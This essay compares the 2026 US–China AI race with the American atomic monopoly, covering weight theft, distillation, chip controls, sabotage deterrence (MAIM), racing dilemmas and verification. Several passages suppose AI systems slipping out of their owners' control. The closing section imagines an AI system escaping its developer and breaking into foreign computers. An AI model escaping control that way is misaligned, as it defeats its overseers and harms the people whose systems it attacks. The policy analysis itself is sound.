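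All the estimates also leave out models that developers have not released. If American companies tested their models for longer before release, the gap between public models would shrink even though nobody had caught up.

### Stealing the finished product

The Soviet Union could not build a bomb from Fuchs's description of the implosion design until it had made six kilograms of plutonium. A spy who copied the weights of an AI model would have the finished product and would skip all the steps needed to make that model, including the research, the data collection and the months of computing.

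Someone who stole an AI model would still need chips to run it. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 by downloading its weights and running them on rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. A government or a criminal gang could easily afford to run a stolen model for some purposes.

Using a model on a large scale also takes computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's. If both countries had the same model and devoted all their chips to it, the United States could run about 16 copies for every Chinese one. This advantage would matter most if the copies were doing research.

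A stolen model also goes out of date. If a country four months behind steals the leader's newest model on the day it is finished, the gap disappears. But if both sides keep their old pace, the thief's own program takes four months to reach the level of the stolen model, and by then the country is four months behind again. It can avoid this only by stealing again or by using the stolen model to speed up its own work. The Soviet Union needed to steal the bomb design only once, because a copy of the 1945 bomb could still destroy a city in 1949.

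ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists theft of weights by spies as one way for Chinese developers to keep up. In 2026 the American government accused Moonshot of training on answers from another company's AI and using restricted chips, not of stealing weights.

Ideas can leak without anyone stealing a model's weights. Ord, whose study of the Manhattan Project covered its Soviet spies, expects key ideas in AI to escape even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), Ord concludes that rival teams would stay close behind and leave the leader little time for work on safety.

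### Learning from the leader's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's ability without repeating the trial and error that produced it. This requires access to the stronger model's service, which the leading companies sell, but not to its weights.

Nothing comparable existed in 1945. Soviet physicists learned from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, but the explosion itself gave them nothing they could use to build one.

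In the most prominent case of 2026, still unproven, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. Heffernan reports that the Chinese embassy called the allegations entirely unfounded.

The Decoder argues that the test results support Kratsios. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so answers copied from its models would contain few good examples of that skill. This could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks and badly on hacking. It is weak evidence, though, because a model can lag in hacking for other reasons. GLM-5.2 had the opposite profile in CAISI's tests, four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall. That result is not evidence about Moonshot, but it shows that Chinese models do not all share the weakness.

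Heffernan summarizes an analysis by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much distillation helps China as a whole. It found that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead was about six and a half months, and the analysis credits distillation with recovering roughly half.

ChinaTalk gives almost the same two figures but attributes the difference to everything Chinese developers gain by following closely, which it calls "drafting", after cyclists who ride in each other's slipstream. They can use efficiency improvements that American companies have already proved, buy the same training materials more cheaply and read what American researchers publish. This reading seems safer because the estimate is the predicted lead minus the actual one, so it includes any Chinese advantage that the prediction left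 out, such as clever engineering or smuggled chips.

If these figures are roughly right, following the leader cuts China's lag by about half, while espionage saved the Soviet Union about one year out of five. But learning from the leader also means depending on it, so this can keep a follower close but cannot by itself put it in front. ChinaTalk points out that if American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese developers would have about six months less of fresh models to learn from.

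### Chips and uranium

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, much as Groves tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union. Hatz finds that several governance proposals treat chips as equivalent to fissile material, the physical input that a rival can't do without.

In one respect, chips are a better target for supply restrictions than uranium was. Stalin could get around the uranium purchases by using forced labor to mine poor ore, but forced labor can't replace the few extremely specialized factories that make advanced chips. According to 80,000 Hours, China's AI industry still depends on American chips.

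But a shortage of chips costs a follower less than the ratio of computing power suggests. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with less than a tenth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, against 150 for GPT-5, which was nearly six months older. (Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.)

The Institute for Progress figures give a rough idea of what more chips are worth. An advantage of 16 to 1 is four doublings. If it produces a 13-month lead and each doubling counts equally, then

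value of one doubling = 13 ÷ 4 ≈ 3 months

Doubling China's supply of chips, or halving the American supply, would therefore shorten the American lead by about three months, before counting any effect of distillation. This is only a rule of thumb, but it explains why large changes in chip supply can have a modest effect on the lead.

Export controls on chips also leak. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States does not allow it to buy, and Heffernan mentions accusations that it trained partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand. The captured German uranium was a similar leak. But the uranium purchases could no longer prevent a Soviet bomb after the Soviet Union had built one, whereas export controls can keep slowing a rival after it has built a good model, because a developer needs more chips for each new generation of models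 and still more to serve its users.

Chip controls may be working better than they did at first. Ahmed attributes the possible nine-month gap to export controls, Chinese chip systems that are still maturing and an American crackdown on distillation. Over a longer period, according to DW, China has narrowed the gap from up to five years to a few months, partly by building many open models on "good enough" technology.

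### Private companies and open weights

In the 1940s the American government owned the bombs and controlled the plants that made them. Today private companies build the leading AI models and have to sell access to pay for them, which also gives competitors a chance to copy the models' answers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese developers. Even if the American companies stayed ahead of one Chinese developer, another could catch up. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have all had models near the front of the Chinese field.

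Open weights spread a follower's success in AI to everyone else, whereas the Soviet bomb did not give Britain one. When a Chinese developer publishes its model's weights, any government or company with enough chips can run the same model that day. The leader's head start over the rest of the world is then no longer than its head start over the best open-weight developer.

Much of this spread is ordinary business. El Financiero reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models and run them on local servers. Polsia, a San Francisco startup, cut its AI costs from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

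A model several months behind can still be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its hacking index, had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai's own tests had made the model look closer to the frontier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat two leading American models on one benchmark and trailed them on another.

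Nobody can withdraw a model after its weights are public. AISI warns that users can remove the model's safeguards and run copies where no developer can monitor them. Defenders therefore have perhaps four to seven months to prepare between the first closed model that can carry out a new kind of attack and the first open one that can.

These differences are among the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Critics cited by Hatz add that AI is useful throughout the economy and hard to detect. Hatz thinks the comparison can be instructive even where it fails. Control of inputs is a good example, because a policy that slows one national program may do little about a model that anyone can download.

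### When AI does the research

AI models can write code, run experiments and suggest ways to improve their successors. If they become good enough at this, the leader's better models could help it widen its lead. Atomic bombs did not feed back into their own development in this way, since a stockpile did not help Los Alamos design the next bomb or Hanford's reactors produce more plutonium.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the strongest version of this idea the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over most or all of AI research. Progress would then depend mainly on the quality of each side's models, so even a small lead would grow faster and faster until nobody could catch up. The leader could use that lead to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

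Suppose the leader and the follower each gain 14 ECI points a year, the recent pace of the frontier, and the follower is four months behind. The gap is then 4.7 points, and it stays constant while both keep that pace. Now suppose AI doubles the leader's research pace to 28 points a year. The table shows what happens if the follower keeps its old pace, and if it instead matches every new model four months later.

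| Months after the leader speeds up | Old pace: gap in points | Old pace: lag in months | Matches each model: gap in points | Matches each model: lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.7 | 4 | 4.7 | 4 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 4 | 9.3 | 4 |
| 12 | 18.7 | 8 | 9.3 | 4 |
| 24 | 32.7 | 14 | 9.3 | 4 |

For the first four months the lag stays the same in both cases, because the follower is still reaching levels that the leader passed before it sped up. The gap in points doubles over the same period, so anyone watching only the lag in months would notice the change late.

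The last two columns also show that faster research doesn't necessarily lengthen the lag. If a follower can copy the leader's methods, or goes through the same acceleration four months later, it stays four months behind however fast both are moving. But a four-month lead would matter more when progress is faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues cite, argues that in a rapid acceleration a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from systems far beyond it. The lag itself would grow only if something stopped the follower from speeding up too. A chip shortage could do that, since automated researchers run on chips.

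The evidence from 2026 does not yet show a runaway lead. Epoch's frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Progress sped up then, from about 6 points a year, but a self-reinforcing lead should make the line bend upwards again. The straight line does not prove that AI is contributing little to research, because each further point may be harder to gain and help from AI may be what keeps the pace steady.

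Open-weight models were still only months behind the leading models in October 2026, which so far counts against an older prediction. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch to investors that said the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later rounds, though those rounds have barely begun.

Other evidence suggests that the gap is widening. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from two closed American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its estimate that open models trail by four to seven months covers models that had caught up with the February frontier, before those jumps, and it cautions that future open models may not make similar ones. Kimi K3's poor hacking results in July also fit a widening gap, as does Epoch's October estimate of six to seven months. But a jump by the leader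 always widens the gap until the next good open model appears. Even if Chinese models do fall nine months behind, the causes Ahmed gives, chips and the crackdown on distillation, don't require AI to be speeding up its own development.

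## Would a lead in AI create the same pressures to share control or to attack?

A lead in AI would create the same pressures only if other countries feared what the leader could do with it. When the United States first used atomic bombs in 1945, no other country had any to retaliate with. Several countries now have nuclear weapons, so a state that used AI to attack China or Russia would have to expect nuclear retaliation unless its AI could prevent it.

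### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines "decisive strategic advantage" as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The atomic monopoly never gave the United States anything like that.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for AI to give one state such a military advantage. Military capability would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement or see it coming and intervene. AI would also have to take away a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

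*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence by tracking submarines that now rely on staying hidden, finding mobile missile launchers, or making a reliable missile defense possible. It distinguishes these capabilities from weapons that would leave the deterrent intact, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure.

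Defeating a deterrent would require near perfection. Suppose a rival has *N* warheads, an attack destroys a share *k* of them before launch, and defenses stop a share *d* of the rest. Then

warheads that arrive = *N* × (1 − *k*) × (1 − *d*)

The table uses invented numbers for a rival with 300 warheads and treats each warhead separately.

| Destroyed before launch | Stopped in flight | Warheads that arrive, on average | Chance that at least one arrives |
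| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 50% | 15 | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 50% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.03 | 3% |

Even in the third row, the attacker faces a one-in-four risk of a nuclear explosion on its territory. Real failures would tend to occur together. One missed submarine could launch many warheads, while an attack that cut commanders off from their forces might prevent the whole arsenal from being launched. The attacker would also have to rely on its estimates without ever having tested the full plan.

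Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, to give its owner complete dominance over states without it. Patell and Guest, however, cite work by Coates, who thinks that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not produce a decisive strategic advantage. They also cite Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organization, on the many demanding technical conditions such an advantage would require. According to The Washington Times (2025), Mitre nonetheless told the Senate that advanced AI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon". These views are compatible, because an unlikely weapon can still be worth preparing for.

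Rival governments may act before they know whether a lead in AI would give another country the advantage they fear. Patell and Guest argue that a rival that believes it faces such a threat may take extreme preventive action, even if the technology could never deliver that advantage.

### Who would attack whom?

Advocates of preventive war in the 1940s wanted the leader to strike the laggard, while much of the writing on AI expects the reverse. In Powell's model, a state that is growing stronger gives its rival a reason to attack. In 1946 the rising state was the Soviet Union, because the United States already had the bomb. In a race to build superintelligence, the rising state would be the leader, because it would still be building its decisive weapon.

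| Situation | State growing stronger | State with a reason to attack | What it would want to prevent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American atomic monopoly | Soviet Union | United States | A Soviet bomb |
| Race before anyone has decisive AI | Leader | Laggard | The leader's dominance |
| Leader has decisive AI and a rival is close behind | Laggard | Leader | The loss of its monopoly |

The laggard in AI also has more means of attack than the Soviet Union had. Stalin could not have mounted a large bombing raid on Oak Ridge, but hackers can reach a data center from another continent, and missiles can destroy one. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

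The change in which side is more likely to attack may be temporary. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three ways in which pressure for preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI) could lead to war. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They concluded that the probability of such a war was low in absolute terms, but thought a state was more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. In that case the leader would be the more likely attacker, as in the 1940s. Some Americans have already discussed striking Chinese data centers before China develops AGI.

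Patell and Guest place Burdette at the low end of published views on preventive conflict and Hendrycks at the high end. The two views may be closer than that ranking suggests, because a low chance of war is compatible with a great deal of sabotage. A low estimate is also less reassuring if officials believe that a rival is months away from dominating them. No government has yet had to decide how to respond in that situation, and caution in ordinary times may not predict what a government would do.

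### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of sabotage could keep any state from seeking an AI monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a state tried to build an AI system that could dominate its rivals, or that it might lose control of, those rivals would disable the project before it was finished. They could choose from increasingly serious steps:

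1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and offices.
2. Secretly damaging the project, for example by corrupting its training data or making its chips fail more often.
3. Openly hacking data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Bombing data centers or power plants.
5. Threatening or attacking targets unrelated to AI.

Defending against all of this would be very hard. They estimate that a large underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. The data center would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal employees. They want states to agree not to build such fortifications, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972 to preserve deterrence. They also recommend building data centers far from cities and making clear in advance what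 would provoke an attack.

The scheme depends on a state knowing when to act. A missile launch is visible, but a dangerous training run can look much like a harmless one. A state may wait until the system is finished, or act too early and start a conflict over an ordinary commercial model. A similar problem made it hard to time a strike on the Soviet bomb program.

Sabotage also loses much of its deterrent effect if it stays secret. Hendrycks and colleagues value secret sabotage partly because training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer may mistake an attack for a technical fault. But a government that doesn't know a rival has attacked it won't learn to fear the next attack, and the rival risks retaliation if it reveals what it did.

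Soviet engineers would have needed years to rebuild a destroyed plutonium complex. Sabotage of an AI developer would not have to cause such a long delay, because the lead in AI during 2026 was only a few months. Setting the leader back by six months could erase most or all of it. But developers can keep copies of a model's weights in several places, so bombing one building might not cause even that much delay.

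*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to the idea of great powers enforcing limits by threatening to attack each other. It proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasize resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead and however fast the technology moves. If those preparations worked, a rival's lead would be less frightening and the United States would have less reason to attack.

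### Why racing might be self-defeating

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The case for such a program rests on the assumption that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that assumption for the sake of argument and try to show that, if it is true, racing is extremely dangerous.

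If superintelligence can defeat a nuclear deterrent, rivals have a strong reason to attack the leader's project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman think the leader could escape this danger only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race themselves. They note that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so that phrase would understandably alarm Moscow and Beijing.

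An AI system that could overpower any army would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. The system would give that state a decisive advantage only if it improved very quickly, which is also when it would be hardest to control. Even if its owners kept control, they would have enough power at home to endanger democratic government.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare this willingness to take risks with Arthur Compton's decision before the Trinity test. Manhattan Project scientists had worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10 percent because losing to a rival seemed worse.

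Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back if it believes the other will too. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Which one applies depends on how likely a lone racer is to win, which requires avoiding war, keeping control of its AI and preserving its political system. If winning is worth 100 to a state, mutual restraint 60 and failure nothing, then racing against a state that holds back is the better bet only when the chance of winning is above 60%.

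| Chance of getting past each danger | Chance of getting past all three | Expected value of racing alone | Best response to a rival's restraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 51% | 51 | Hold back |
| 90% | 73% | 73 | Race |

A modest disagreement about the risks can change the answer. The argument against racing is convincing to someone who thinks each danger is serious, but an official who thinks the dangers are manageable has a reason to race even if the rival holds back. Researchers at RAND have found that a prisoner's dilemma could arise between the United States and China, since each may fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge.

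A trust dilemma can also end in a race. If each side expects the other to build superintelligence, holding back means losing, so both race even though neither wants to. To avoid this, each side needs a way to check what the other is doing.

### Promising not to use a lead

A leader could also keep its lead and try to convince rivals that it would not use that lead to destroy them, a strategy Patell and Guest call restraint. This reverses the commitment problem of 1946, because the leader has to make the promise and its rivals have to decide whether to believe it.

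Patell and Guest think this is hard for two reasons. A decisive advantage would change what the leader could gain by breaking its word, so its conduct today is weak evidence of how it would act then. Its intentions might also change, because new officials take office and power may change the officials already in office.

Most of the usual ways of showing good faith work badly under these conditions. A government can spend money or make a public promise to show that it means well, but a government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would do the same to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable. If it later broke a promise to an enemy, its voters might not punish it, and other countries might no longer be able to.

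Patell and Guest see more promise in penalties that the leader would suffer only if it broke its word. It could, for example, place assets in escrow, recover them by behaving well and forfeit them otherwise. But the penalty works only if

value of the forfeited assets > gain from breaking the promise

A decisive advantage might be worth more than any assets the leader would agree to put at risk. It might also let the leader seize them back.

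Another option is to make the promise harder to break, for instance by training AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty and refuse requests to attack them. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Outsiders would also find it hard to confirm that a model refused such requests, that its owners had not altered it since it was checked, and that it would not help build a successor that would carry them out.

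Patell and Guest concede these points but argue that restraint doesn't have to be perfect. A rival would be unsure whether AI could give a decisive advantage, whether the United States would gain it first, and whether the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. If the rival puts each chance at 50 percent, its overall risk of being destroyed is 12.5 percent. If American restraint lowers the chance of the advantage being used this way to 20 percent, the overall risk falls to 5 percent. Suppose attacking now would certainly remove the risk, but would do the rival a tenth as much harm as being destroyed later. The rival would then have a reason to attack at 12.5 percent but not at 5 percent.

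This argument works best when the rival is fairly uncertain. If the rival became sure that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it, Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not reassure it.

### What an agreement would have to control

The Baruch Plan has had some influence on AI policy. Hatz finds that one group of researchers has revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control for emerging technologies. But an international authority for AI would have a different job from the one proposed in 1946.

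| | Atomic energy in 1946 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main physical input | Uranium and thorium | Advanced chips |
| What inspectors would check | Mines, reactors and enrichment plants | Data centers and the computations inside them |
| Who owns the leading projects | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian value | Mostly in the future | Already large |
| Point at which more stops mattering | When each side can destroy the other | Unknown |

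Patell and Guest say that inspectors would have to verify both that the AI systems they know about are safe and that there are no powerful systems they don't know about. Checking for unknown systems partly means finding buildings and chips. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily spot undeclared data centers. They also propose that chips measure how long signals take to arrive from several known places. This could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, which is usually enough to tell which country it is in.

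Finding a data center doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Owners can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards, so inspectors would have to recheck models they had already approved. Hardware that limits what chips can compute might help, but it could take several years to develop.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be largely separate from the economy, as in past cases where verification worked. That would probably be true of a secret government program, but much less so of a company that trains its most powerful models to sell them.

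Inspections in 1946 could have shown the United States where to bomb Soviet industry, whereas inspectors of an AI project might learn technical secrets that helped their own country catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI system examine the code on site and report only whether the project complied with the agreement. This could solve the problem if both governments trusted the system, but each would have to make sure that the other had not tampered with it.

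**Private ownership.** In 1945 Groves could close an atomic plant by giving an order, but an American government that signed an AI agreement would have to make private companies obey it. Rivals may put little weight on the distinction between the state and private business. Patell and Guest cite a study by Xiao, which found that Chinese military researchers reacting to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

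A ban on atomic bombs would have cost ordinary businesses little in 1946, whereas a limit on AI could affect products that companies already sell. Patell and Guest point out that such a limit might also have to restrict useful research. Even an AI system that can't design weapons might make a scientific discovery that leads to a weapon.

In 1946 Henry Wallace argued that extra atomic bombs would be worth little once each side could destroy the other's main cities. Two countries at that point can agree on limits without fearing for their survival. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

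Nobody knows whether AI has a comparable level beyond which further progress makes little strategic difference. If it doesn't, a freeze would keep one country ahead, and the country behind would have good reason to object. But if AI can't defeat nuclear deterrents, they may already provide a kind of stopping point. A nuclear power could fall behind in AI and still be able to retaliate, though it might lose a great deal of money and influence.

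### Slowing down while ahead

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, a proponent of MAIM who is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. He called on AI researchers to leave their "default path" and build technology that gives people more power over their lives, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

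A country that pauses AI development by itself uses up its lead. If it is six months ahead and stops for a year, a rival that keeps its pace will pass it halfway through. A short pause might shrink the American lead by less than the length of the pause, though, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. A longer pause would eventually require Chinese cooperation.

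Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2025 that a voluntary moratorium would fail even if other countries joined. They thought that armed forces wanted the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This is a serious objection to a long pause without verification, but a weaker one to a pause of a few weeks to fix a known safety problem, which a company might want for its own reasons.

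The American government rejected a general slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that AI-based attacks came mainly from Chinese models and that the best defense was to keep American laboratories at the frontier. "We must stay ahead," he said (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). President Trump went further, saying "whoever wins SI wins". His administration uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean AI in general.

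### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials nevertheless discussed AI during economic consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up what the White House called a Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that it was to meet by November. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

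On 10 November, a week before he left for China, Bessent described the aims of the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. They had also agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

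On 16 November, three days before the leaders met again, Washington tightened its chip controls. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule required licenses to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempted US-based companies. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in overseas data centers. China threatened countermeasures.

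Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account was less specific. According to China's official news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

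Trump's position on regulation was unclear. During the same trip, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Frudd reports his condition that regulation must not "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the chip dispute also remained unresolved. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

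These commitments are much smaller than those in the Baruch Plan. In 2026 neither government offered to limit how capable its AI could become. A rule that people must take part in military decisions doesn't change the American lead, so both governments could accept it without agreeing on how long that lead would last. The rule would be hard to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or only approved what a machine recommended.

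The incident channel is modest in scope, but it may be more useful than it seems. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and broke into foreign computers, the victim might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack, especially if each side already expected sabotage from the other. A prompt warning could reduce that risk without requiring either country to slow down, though the victim would still have to decide whether to believe it.
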